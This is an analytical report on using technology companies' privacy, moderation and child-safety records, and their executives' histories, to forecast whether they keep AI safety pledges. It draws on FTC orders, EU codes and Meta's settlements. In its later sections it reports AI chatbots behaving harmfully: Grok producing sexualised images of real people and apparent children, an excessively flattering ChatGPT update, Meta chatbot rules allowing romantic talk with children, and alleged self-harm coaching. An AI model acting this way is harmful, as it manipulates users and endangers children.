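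The audits required by these orders do not seem to have exposed the breaches either. A *Wall Street Journal* article brought Google's tracking to public attention in February 2012, according to Inside Privacy, and Twitter disclosed its conduct in 2019, according to Pixel Envy's *FTC Fines Twitter $150 Million for Using Security Features for Targeted Advertising*. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, urged the agency to make clear that obtaining an assessment does not by itself protect a company. Facebook's 2019 order required its assessor to gather evidence independently and not rely mainly on what managers said. A coder should therefore not treat a passed audit as proof that a company kept a promise unless the auditor gathered evidence in this way.

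These three companies appear here because they reoffended, so their records cannot show how often companies under an order reoffend. Along with Microsoft, they make up four companies connected to today's AI pledges that had FTC privacy orders by 2012, and all but Microsoft later paid for violating their orders. That proportion is striking, but four cases are far too few to establish a base rate.

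### Microsoft after 2002, and Apple

Microsoft looks like the counterexample. In August 2002 it settled FTC charges over Passport, a service that let people sign in to many websites with one password. The FTC alleged that Microsoft had overstated Passport's security, said that purchases made with its payment service were safer when most were not, collected a sign-in history that its privacy policy did not mention, and falsely told parents that they controlled what websites could collect from their children. Steve Ballmer was chief executive, and Brad Smith, who later became the company's president, was general counsel. Smith told Microsoft's press service that the FTC had approached the company about how it "described" some of its measures (Microsoft, 2002).

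No penalty followed for breaching that order. Size doesn't explain this, because Passport had more than 200 million users in 2002, more than the people whose security details Twitter misused. But Microsoft's later record has problems.

In 2023, under Satya Nadella, Microsoft paid $20 million over its Xbox gaming service. The FTC alleged that until late 2021 the company asked children under 13 for details such as a phone number before involving a parent. It also alleged that from 2015 to 2020 Microsoft kept data, sometimes for years, from children whose parents never completed the sign-up. The agency brought the case under a children's privacy law, and its announcement did not mention the 2002 order, which covered only Passport and similar services. But both cases concerned parents' control over their children's data. A coder would therefore record a repeat offence for Microsoft if they counted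 repeated subjects, but not if they counted breaches of orders.

Other companies have had similar cases. Google paid $170 million in 2019 over children's data on YouTube, and Amazon paid $25 million in 2023 over children's voice recordings on Alexa. A comparison that counts the Xbox case against Microsoft should also count these cases against Google and Amazon.

Microsoft also owns LinkedIn, which the Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined €310 million for analysing members' behaviour and targeting adverts at them without a valid legal basis. Unlike the FTC settlements, this is a regulator's formal ruling, although *LinkedIn fined €310M over behavioural advertising* lists it as still under appeal in September 2026. It belongs in a separate category from breaches of specific promises, because the Commission mainly found that LinkedIn lacked legal grounds for what it did.

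Microsoft, which received an early order, therefore has few later breaches only if breaches are counted in the narrowest way. Its record is still better than those of the three companies that paid penalties for breaching their orders.

Apple had no FTC privacy order in the years these cases cover, so it could only score zero for breached orders. Its reputation for privacy rests on other evidence, such as encryption and a feature that lets iPhone owners stop apps from tracking them. But users sued it for allegedly eavesdropping through Siri, its voice assistant. In 2025, after the British government demanded access to users' data, Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from customers in the UK. Under the four-way coding for AI pledges, Apple openly rewrote a promise. Complying in secret would have been worse, but British customers still lost the protection.

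### What the Ranking Digital Rights index measures

Ranking Digital Rights, a research initiative, grades large technology companies on how far they respect users' rights. Its latest index of these companies covers 43 services from 14 companies in three areas: corporate governance, freedom of expression and privacy (Ranking Digital Rights, *Executive Summary*, 2025). The 2026 edition covers telephone companies (Ranking Digital Rights, 2026). The researchers look for evidence in what each company publishes. For example, they check whether it explains which data it collects, how it responds to governments that ask for data, and how it would notify users of a leak.

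| Company | Total score | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50% | 52% |
| Google (Alphabet) | 49% | 49% |
| Meta | 47% | 46% |
| Apple | 44% | 55% |
| Amazon | 27% | In the lowest two of 14 |

The privacy scores for the first four come from the World Benchmarking Alliance, which hosted the index in 2025. Apple had the highest privacy score of the 14 companies, but its score of 22 percent for freedom of expression lowered its total.

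Only nine points separate Apple from Meta on privacy in the index, although Apple had no FTC privacy order to breach and Meta paid the largest privacy penalty ever. The index can't capture most of that difference because companies earn points for having clear policies, even if they break them. X is an even better example. It had the largest overall decline in the index's history after Musk bought it, yet Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights* ranks it first for data handling, with 45 percent.

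The index also covers only policies in force on 1 August 2024, so Apple's later withdrawal of encryption in Britain did not affect its score. Scores are difficult to compare over time, too. Google's total fell from 65 percent in 2017 to 49 percent in 2025, but Ranking Digital Rights' *Apple, Inc* points out that most companies' scores dropped when the researchers added indicators on advertising and algorithms in 2020.

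Still, the index has an advantage over a list of FTC cases, because the researchers ask every company the same questions whether or not anyone has complained about it. Amazon, for example, had breached no FTC privacy order by 2022, but its published policies are among the weakest. A count of breached orders would not distinguish it from Apple, which is at the opposite end of the index. A forecaster should keep the two measures separate, since averaging them would hide whether a company promises little or breaks its promises.

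### Whether privacy incentives carry over to AI safety

Some shareholders already use privacy records to judge companies' AI plans. At Amazon's 2025 annual meeting, the campaign group NLPC argued that the company's history of data violations could make customers stop trusting it and so damage its AI business. Predicting that Amazon will skip a safety test is a different claim, and it needs a reason to think the company would treat privacy promises and safety promises alike.

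Like AI safety pledges, privacy promises reassure the public, cost money to keep and are hard for outsiders to check. The FTC alleged that Facebook often decided whether to enforce its privacy rules against an app developer based on whether Facebook benefited financially from the relationship. An AI company that treated its safety rules the same way would apply them strictly to models that earned little and make exceptions for its most profitable one. Facebook allegedly did this while under a legally binding order, whereas the White House accord has no stated means of enforcement.

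A company could carry carelessness, as well as greed, from earlier technologies into its work on AI safety. Twitter told users it was collecting their data for security, then also used it for advertising. Whether managers knew about this or nobody checked, the company had no effective way to make a new use of data conform to an old promise. A safety framework requires the same sort of discipline, because someone has to remember, perhaps two years later and under pressure to launch, that the company promised to run a certain test first.

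The main argument against using a company's privacy record to predict its conduct on AI safety is that advertising gave these companies an unusually direct reason to break their promises. More personal data made adverts more valuable, and users rarely noticed the loss of privacy. Skipping a test for biological weapons risks produces no comparable income. Microsoft's history gives this argument some support. The larger of its two penalties described above was for LinkedIn, which sells targeted adverts, and the smaller was for Xbox, its gaming business, although Microsoft was responsible for both.

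AI developers may also have more to lose from a safety failure than from a privacy violation, much as chemical companies had more to lose from an explosion than from routine pollution. If a model helped someone carry out an attack, its developer could face lawsuits, new laws and the loss of major customers. But this risk restrains a company only if its managers think a failure is likely, and competition gives them a reason to persuade themselves that it isn't.

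Advertising does not explain every case. The charges over Passport in 2002 and over Twitter's 2009 hacks concerned exaggerated claims about security, which neither company needed to make to sell more adverts. Both cases are closer to that of an AI company overstating how well it has protected its model weights. Buzz is probably the best comparison, because AI companies are also tempted to launch first and correct problems later. Google was entering a market in which Facebook was well ahead, and it signed up its existing email users in ways that its own policy ruled out.

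A coder should therefore note the apparent motive in each entry in the record. Google's entry for Buzz should affect a forecast about rushed model releases more than its entry for Safari, even though Safari was the repeat offence and brought the fine. Motive also matters when reading Apple's good record. Apple makes most of its money from devices, and privacy helps to sell them, so it has seldom had to choose between its privacy promises and its revenue. That may be why its reputation was such a poor guide to its performance on the 2023 White House commitments, where it scored lowest of the sixteen companies, although it was also the last to join.

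A company's privacy record doesn't justify a large change in expectations about its conduct on AI safety. Kedia and colleagues found only a modest link between unrelated kinds of misconduct, and no comparable study has measured the link between conduct on privacy and conduct on AI safety.

### Promises about user data in AI products

AI companies now hold personal data because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships. How these companies treat their promises about those conversations is more recent evidence than Buzz or Passport, and it covers companies with no record on earlier technologies. The examples below are only some of the relevant cases, so readers cannot use them to rank the companies.

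Until August 2025, Anthropic told consumers that it did not train its models on their conversations by default. It then asked users to decide whether it could train on their new chats, with the switch already set to allow it, and extended data retention from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Anthropic gave notice and did not apply the change to old chats that users left untouched, so it revised its promise rather than breaking it. The FTC complained that Google had not asked users first when it launched Buzz, although its policy at the time promised to. But a preset switch is a weak way to ask, and *SoK* notes that the European Union's highest court has ruled pre-ticked consent boxes illegal.

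OpenAI's main case in 2025 shows why researchers coding a company's record need to know who made the decision. OpenAI had told users that it would erase deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025 a US court ordered it to preserve them as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*. OpenAI objected but had to comply, and the requirement to keep new chats ended that September. OpenAI did not delete chats as promised during those months, but this is almost no evidence of how it treats its promises when it is free to keep them.

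Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the adverts and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram, except in a few places such as the European Union and the UK. Meta announced the change more than two months in advance, so it is not a breach in itself. But it brings the advertising incentive into Meta's AI products, which weakens the claim that the company's old privacy problems belong to a different line of business.

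In February 2026, OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States. It promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and never to sell them users' data. Facebook made a similar promise about advertisers before 2011, and the FTC accused the company of breaking it. Outsiders still cannot verify OpenAI's promise, because they cannot tell from the adverts users see what data passes between the company and its advertisers.

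## Reading a company's record on content moderation and child safety

A company's record on content moderation and child safety should be more useful for predicting its conduct on AI safety than its record on privacy. To keep a social network safe, a company has to look for harm that its own product causes or spreads, accept higher costs or lower revenue to limit it, and report honestly on the results. An AI developer takes on much the same job when it promises to test a model for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and publish its findings. Most privacy promises, by contrast, require a company to refrain from doing something with data it already holds.

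A company's record on content moderation is an imperfect guide to its conduct on AI safety. People disagree about which posts a platform should remove, and a company that removes few may be protecting free speech rather than saving money. By contrast, hardly anyone argues that a chatbot should help strangers make nerve gas. Features a company designs itself, such as feeds and notifications, are a better comparison, because the company can't blame its users for them.

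### The EU code on hate speech

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a voluntary EU code on illegal hate speech. Their main promise, according to *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (2025), was to review most reported posts within 24 hours and remove any that were hate speech. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then tested the companies repeatedly. In each test, organisations that specialise in hate speech spent about six weeks reporting posts they considered illegal and recording what each platform did. In the 2021 test, 35 organisations sent 4,543 reports, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021).

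The table gives the percentage of reported posts that each platform removed, followed in brackets by the percentage it reviewed within 24 hours.

| Round | Facebook | YouTube | Twitter | Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 28 (50) | 49 (61) | 19 (24) | – | – |
| Spring 2017 | 67 (58) | 66 (43) | 37 (39) | – | – |
| Late 2017 | 80 (89) | 75 (63) | 46 (80) | – | – |
| Late 2018 | 82 (93) | 85 (84) | 44 (88) | 71 (77) | – |
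| Late 2019 | 88 (96) | 80 (82) | 36 (77) | 42 (92) | – |
| Spring 2021 | 70 (82) | 59 (89) | 50 (82) | 66 (62) | 80 (83) |
| Spring 2022 | 69 (64) | 90 (83) | 45 (54) | 58 (57) | 60 (92) |

Tech Monitor reported that between 2016 and 2018 the platforms increased the share of reports they reviewed within a day from 40 to 89 percent, and the share of reported content they removed from 28 to 72 percent. By 2022 the share reviewed within a day had fallen to 64 percent. Every platform was still keeping its promise on speed, because the code required them to review only a majority of reports within a day, as the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) points out. Scoring the promise only as "kept" or "broken" would have missed the decline.

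Twitter removed the smallest share in all seven rounds, and never more than half. Some of the gap may reflect honest disagreement about what is illegal. Facebook, for instance, disputed 15.5 percent of the reports it received in 2022. But Twitter removed 24 percentage points less than Facebook that year. All seven rounds took place before Elon Musk bought Twitter.

The other platforms' positions were much less stable. YouTube rose from fourth of five in 2021 to first in 2022, while TikTok fell from first to third. The rank correlation between the two years, which measures how closely the orderings agree on a scale from -1 to 1, is only 0.3, or -0.4 without Twitter. The code therefore provides good evidence that Twitter stayed at the bottom, but almost none that the others kept their order.

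A company's record can also hide large differences between its products. In late 2019, Facebook removed 88 percent of reported posts and Instagram 42 percent, although Meta owned both. Someone using these figures to forecast how Meta will treat its AI models would have to decide which of the two its AI division resembles.

In 2022 the platforms also removed a larger share of the posts reported through special channels for recognised organisations than of those reported through channels open to everyone. The gap was 25 percentage points, up from 13.5 the year before. AI companies usually know when an outside evaluator is testing a model, so a good result in an official test may likewise overstate how well they handle problems that ordinary users report.

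X, as Musk renamed Twitter, was still a signatory in the most recent round, in late 2025. According to the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), the Commission changed the method so much that it considers the results incomparable with those of earlier rounds, including the ones from before the sale. Electron Libre compared them anyway and reported a slight fall in removals, from about 64 to 60.6 percent. The code is also no longer purely voluntary. Since 2025 it has been part of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the largest signatories must pay for independent audits every year.

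### Leaving the disinformation code, and staying in it

A separate EU code covers disinformation. Companies first signed it in 2018 and agreed a stronger version in June 2022. Twitter signed both but withdrew in May 2023, seven months after Musk bought it. In the four-way coding for AI pledges, Twitter's withdrawal belongs with promises that a company rewrites or withdraws. Twitter remained in the hate speech code, which shows that a company can treat two similar pledges differently.

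That September, the analysis company TrustLab published a comparison of six platforms in Spain, Poland and Slovakia. Disinformation was easiest to find on X and hardest on YouTube. This fits the idea that companies that leave a code behave worse than those that stay, although X might have come last even if it had stayed.

Staying in the code was weak evidence that a company kept its promises. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of researchers and fact-checkers, found that work by Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok on media literacy, fact-checking and access for researchers was limited and inconsistent in the first half of 2024. In early 2025, shortly before the code became part of the Digital Services Act, the large platforms also cut the number of measures they had signed up to, by 31 percent according to the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International. X's exit was much more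 visible than these cuts, so a forecaster who relied on headlines would have overestimated the difference between X and the others.

### Meta's research on teenagers and its changes of policy

In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* published internal Facebook research on teenagers. According to one 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook said the newspaper had misrepresented the research. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), state attorneys general began an investigation after these reports, and that investigation led to a lawsuit by 29 states in 2023.

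The leak counts against Meta because it showed a difference between what the company's staff knew and what it told the public. For a forecast about AI, that difference matters more than the existence of the research, because developers' published test results are of little use if they leave out the bad ones. The leak does not prove that Instagram was worse for teenagers than its competitors, which may never have studied the question.

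Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram in 2024, which automatically limited who could contact young users and what those users saw. A year later Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, and a group of academics tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers and judged that only eight worked fully. Meta disputed this, and Béjar was already a prominent critic of the company. Their test is still a better measure of whether Meta kept its promises than a count of lawsuits, because they checked whether the promised protections existed and worked.

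In January 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users add notes to misleading posts instead. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech. Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company would "catch less bad stuff" but said it would also remove fewer innocent posts by mistake. Because Meta announced the change, it revised its policy rather than breaking a promise. But Zuckerberg called the recent election a cultural tipping point, and made the announcement less than two weeks before Trump returned to office. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that Meta's voluntary safety rules depend partly on who holds power in Washington.

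### The verdicts and the settlement

New Mexico's attorney general took Meta to trial over child safety before the other states did. In March 2026 a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misrepresenting how safe Instagram and Facebook were, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). In August a judge added $567 million and ordered Meta to improve its age verification and its handling of child sexual abuse reports, and to limit how its chatbots interact with children. Meta said it would appeal, as Newsday's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports.

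On 26 August 2026, a week into a trial in California, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), reports of the amount differ because the main agreement is worth up to $17.1 billion, but Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, bringing the total to about $18 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the main agreement still needed a federal judge's approval when the parties announced it.

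The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift.
- Meta must respond within six hours to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content.
- An independent auditor checks compliance and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.
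- Meta may not make false or misleading statements about its safety features.

Most of the terms last ten years, although the daily limit and night-time block initially run for five, according to CyberInsider. Unlike Instagram's earlier protections, these terms can be enforced by a court and include numbers that an outsider can check.

The settlement also depends partly on Meta's competitors. Meta owes at least $12.1 billion whatever they do. If they make similar commitments, it owes another $5 billion and the daily limit drops to one hour. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for tying the extra payment to competitors' commitments. AI developers loosened their pause commitments in case competitors did less. Meta's settlement instead sets a fixed minimum and adds stricter rules if others join, and an AI company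 could structure a pause commitment the same way.

A second New Mexico case shows how misleading a count of violations can be. It concerned Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data from about 87 million Facebook profiles. In September 2026 jurors found that Facebook had misled people about privacy and content moderation, and in October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. The jury counted more than 43 million violations. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) explains that the jury treated some statements as having deceived the state's whole population, about 2.1 million people. The total therefore implies roughly twenty misleading statements out of the 34 jurors considered. The maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation would have totaled $219 billion, according to Hendricks's *'No corporation is too powerful'* (2026).

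| Case | Outcome | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | Jury verdict and judge's order; Meta said it would appeal | $942 million |
| 47 states and others, child safety | Settlement without admission | $12.1 to $17.1 billion |
| Texas | Separate settlement | Over $1 billion |
| New Mexico, privacy and moderation | Jury verdict and judge's order; Meta said it would appeal | $25 billion |

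The largest award came from the case about the oldest conduct. The child safety verdict is more informative about AI because it concerned what the company knew about harm from its products.

### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

In August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document setting rules for the company's AI chatbots allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. It then trained its chatbots to avoid discussing romance, self-harm and eating disorders with teenagers. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built parental controls.

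This is the clearest case of a company's conduct carrying over from an earlier technology to AI. When its employees wrote the rules, Meta already faced lawsuits from dozens of states over children's safety. Messages that New Mexico filed in court suggest why the lawsuits did not prevent this. Meta employees wrote that they had pushed for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, and that managers of the AI products had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively. If the messages are accurate, the staff found the risk and proposed a remedy but executives rejected it, a problem that more thorough model testing would not solve.

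Even so, Meta had a commercial motive here, since romantic chatbots could make teenagers use its apps for longer. Companies mostly don't have that kind of motive to take more extreme AI risks.

### Twitter, X and Grok

Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in October 2022 made an existing weakness in its moderation worse. Twitter's poor results on hate speech began years before the sale, and in the final year before Musk took over, the share of reports it reviewed within a day fell from 82 to 54 percent. Musk then cut the workforce sharply. The company, renamed X, later told Australia's online safety regulator that it had reduced its trust and safety staff by 30 percent and its trust and safety engineers by 80 percent.

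In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X's paid blue ticks misled users about whose identity the company had verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers seeking public data. None of these findings was about harmful posts. The last two concerned outsiders' ability to check what happens on the platform, and outsiders need to be able to make similar checks on AI companies to verify their safety pledges.

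Later that month, X's users began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok complied and often posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

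X first restricted Grok's image generation to paying users. In mid-January 2026 it announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened another later that month. American officials, including the Illinois Attorney General, also pressed for action. When Reuters journalists tested Grok after the new restrictions, it still produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same kinds of request.

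In the Grok case, xAI's terms banned pornographic images of real people, but the company released a tool that made something close to them on request. It acted only after the images had spread widely, and its first fix was incomplete. Those are reasons to doubt that xAI would test a model thoroughly for other dangers before release. The case did not breach the company's Seoul commitments, which concern severe risks such as help with weapons.

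Twitter's history applies only partly to xAI. The two companies came to share an owner and a product, but not most of the staff responsible for Twitter's poor results on hate speech before 2022.

### OpenAI and the eight states

OpenAI never ran a large social network, so it had no comparable record when it released ChatGPT in 2022. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued it in separate state courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

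Hashim and Irwin (2026) point out in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the suits use the same legal approach as New Mexico's case against Meta. The states also make similar accusations, arguing that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it and use it more, and misled them about its safety. Some of the suits go well beyond child safety. They ask courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

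OpenAI replied that it has protections for young users that many competitors lack, and that rules should cover the whole industry. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stricter safeguards and parental controls. These cases are still only allegations, unlike the verdicts against Meta. Florida also sued OpenAI in June, British Columbia sued in September, and private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

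OpenAI's own disclosures give better evidence than the number of suits. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. The company later admitted that some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but that it had released the update anyway because users in trials liked it. Critics accuse Meta of similar decisions, in which measures of use outweighed warnings from staff. In October 2025 OpenAI published an estimate that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI released this figure itself, two months after a family sued over their son's suicide, whereas Meta's research on teenagers became public through a leak.

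### How a forecast from these records would have done

A ranking of companies at the end of 2024 based only on their records on moderation and child safety would have put X last and Meta somewhat above it. xAI would have been given X's rank, and OpenAI would have had no rank.

The forecast would have been accurate for the harms most like those of social media. Meta's chatbot rules and the Grok images both involved children or sexual content, and Meta and xAI acted only after outsiders exposed the problem. The Future of Life Institute's grades for current harms also fit the forecast. In summer 2026 Meta received a D- and xAI an F, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. But these grades are not an independent test, since the reviewers consider major incidents and would have known about both cases.

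The forecast would have done worse on preparations for more extreme risks. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the institute's overall ranking between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, after publishing a more detailed safety framework. In the same year, a jury found that it had misled the public about children's safety. The change in rank overstates Meta's improvement, because its grade moved only from D to D+ while xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek all fell. A prediction that Meta would remain a poor performer would therefore have been right about its grade, though not its rank.

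A forecaster's biggest mistake would have been to treat OpenAI's lack of a record as evidence of good conduct. By 2026 OpenAI faced the same kinds of accusations as Meta, partly because ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the states' lawsuits, so it has more users who might come to harm and draws more attention from lawyers. Families have also brought wrongful-death claims over Google's chatbots. A forecaster who considered only the product, a persuasive companion available to millions of teenagers, would have expected trouble at all of these companies.

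## Leadership continuity and companies without a long record

OpenAI had no history in social media when it released ChatGPT, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, had started his first company in 2005. Elon Musk had run SpaceX for two decades and Tesla for almost 15 years when he founded xAI. If conduct depends mainly on who is in charge, a forecaster can judge a young company by its leaders' earlier careers. Old violations would then also be less informative about a company whose leaders have since left.

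### Following executives who change employer

To separate a company's habits from its leader's, researchers follow executives who change companies, because studying one company under one leader can't distinguish the two. Suppose a company normally has 10 violations a year but has 15 under one chief executive. That person then joins a company that normally has 4, and its total rises to 9. The five extra violations a year at each company seem to be due to the executive. With many such moves, a statistical model can estimate a normal level for each company and an adjustment for each executive.

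*Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) applied this method to slightly over 500 top managers at about 600 large US companies, but it studied business decisions rather than misconduct. Adding the individual managers to the model increased the share of variation it explained by more than four percentage points on average, and managers mattered most for decisions such as acquisitions and cost-cutting. Of the moves between chief executive jobs, 63 percent were to a different industry, so the results are at least relevant to someone who moves from cars to AI.

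Kedia and colleagues tested whether false accounts are linked to the chief executive or the company. They tracked 298 chief executives who had each worked at more than one company, and ran eight versions of the test. Who the chief executive was mattered in six versions, and the company's record of unrelated violations still predicted false accounts in six. On this evidence, a new leader changes the forecast, but the company's past record remains useful for predicting its conduct.

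The part of that finding about executives is weaker, because other researchers have challenged the method. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, found that when a chief executive left for reasons unrelated to the business, the company's policies changed no more than usual afterwards. Unusually large changes followed only the other departures, which suggests that boards often pick a new leader to carry out a change they already want. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and got generally weaker results. When they randomly assigned managers in the data to companies where they had never worked, the managers still seemed to matter about as much.

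Carow (2024) partly defends the method in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model*. When few managers move, the random assignment test can miss real differences between them, so Carow recommends checking each dataset separately. Kedia and colleagues did not report such a check.

Kutter (2022), in *Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes*, linked 28,590 violations at listed US companies to the chief executives in charge. Executives associated with more workplace safety violations also tended to be associated with more employment and environmental violations, but not with more financial offences. The usual doubts about the method apply, but if the pattern is real, an executive's record on physical safety is a better guide to their conduct on AI safety than a dispute with a financial regulator.

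Replacing the leader may not be enough to reform a company. *Meet the new boss*, a thesis on large US companies between 2000 and 2024, tested whether companies that dismissed their chief executive after misconduct were less likely to offend again, and did not find that they were.

### Private legal records and accounting fraud

Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, ran background checks on executives for offences such as drunk driving, drug charges, domestic violence and traffic violations. Chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit accounting fraud themselves. But a chief executive's record did not predict fraud by colleagues or honest accounting errors, so the executives did not seem to spread their disregard for rules through the company.

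Extravagance had the opposite pattern. Chief executives who owned expensive cars, boats and houses were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but their companies had more errors and more fraud by other insiders, and the difference grew the longer they stayed. Davidson and colleagues attribute this to looser control. For AI safety, a leader's effect on control could matter more than the leader's own honesty, because hundreds of other people run the tests and apply the safeguards.

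An early draft put the probability of fraud about 120 percent higher under a chief executive with a legal record, according to Accounting Today's *Executives’ Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud*. In the sample that Kedia and colleagues used, the financial regulator took action over 0.8 percent of companies' annual accounts. A 120 percent increase would raise that to about 1.8 percent, so the regulator would still take no action over more than 98 in 100. Checking executives' records was also expensive, which kept the samples small. So a speeding ticket is no reason to predict that an AI executive will break a safety pledge.

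### Why individuals may be easier to predict

Financial advisers provide much larger samples. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, collected the employment and disciplinary histories of about 1.2 million US advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted only cases that went against the adviser, such as regulators' sanctions and settled customer complaints. In an average year, 0.6 percent of advisers had a new case. Advisers with an earlier case were five times as likely to have a new one, even compared with colleagues in the same firm, county and year.

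| Years since an adviser's misconduct | Chance of a new case that year | Compared with the average adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 18 times |
| 5 | About 4% | About 7 times |
| 9 | 1.5% | 2.5 times |

The first row may be too high, because one series of events can produce complaints in two different years. The decline is still useful to a forecaster. Customers could learn something from a nine-year-old offence, but much less than from a recent one.

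Assadi (2018), in *Empirical Investigation of the Causes and Effects of Misconduct*, studied misconduct among about 10,000 stockbrokers at 3,600 firms. Lasting differences between individuals explained two to five times as much of the variation as lasting differences between firms did.

One likely reason is that an adviser remains the same person, usually doing the same job with the same temptations, while a company keeps its name as its staff, products and owners change. This limits what the finding means for AI, because advisers who mis-sell an annuity at one firm can do the same at the next, whereas a chief executive who moves into AI faces new decisions and shares them with many more people. The fivefold risk for advisers is also hard to compare with the 25 percent increase that Kedia and colleagues found for companies, because they were predicting a different kind of offence from the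 one in the record.

Advisers with misconduct records also tend to end up at the same firms. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of that group found work in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with records. Advisers were more than twice as likely to offend at firms whose executives had records. A new firm can therefore have a clean history even if many of its staff have offended elsewhere, so anyone judging a young company should ask where its leaders worked before and what they decided there.

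Mistral's founders had worked as researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind, but they did not set those companies' policies on privacy or content. Judging Mistral partly by Meta's record would blame its founders for decisions that others made.

### The records of the people in charge

Mark Zuckerberg has led Meta since he co-founded it in 2004, and he controls most of its shareholder votes. All of Meta's privacy and child safety cases therefore arose under him. No statistical method can separate his responsibility from the company's, but a forecaster doesn't need to separate them while he stays. In 2018, he told Congress about the Cambridge Analytica affair, "It was my mistake, and I'm sorry." That apology was a poor guide to Meta's later conduct, which included chatbot rules that allowed romantic conversations with children.

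Elon Musk has a longer record with regulators than any other leader of an AI company. In 2018 the SEC charged him with misleading investors by tweeting that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. He and Tesla each paid $20 million without admitting wrongdoing, and he gave up the chairmanship. Musk has since said the funding was real and he settled under pressure. In 2023 a jury in a shareholders' lawsuit found him not liable.

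SpaceX's conduct is a closer comparison for AI safety, and the evidence is mixed. In November 2020, NASA certified the company's Crew Dragon capsule to carry astronauts after years of joint testing. A month later, SpaceX launched a prototype of its Starship rocket even though the Federal Aviation Administration had refused to let it exceed the legal limit on risk to the public. The rocket exploded on landing and hurt nobody. Musk called the agency's rules for spaceflight "fundamentally broken". Under the same leader, SpaceX met a strict standard for a customer that could withhold its business but ignored a regulator's refusal. No customer holds xAI to its safety pledges the way NASA held SpaceX to its standard.

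Musk has also missed many of his own deadlines. In 2019 he predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but its first small service began in 2025. These were forecasts, not pledges, but they are a reason to expect xAI to miss dates. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. He later said he had expected the letter to fail and wanted his view on record.

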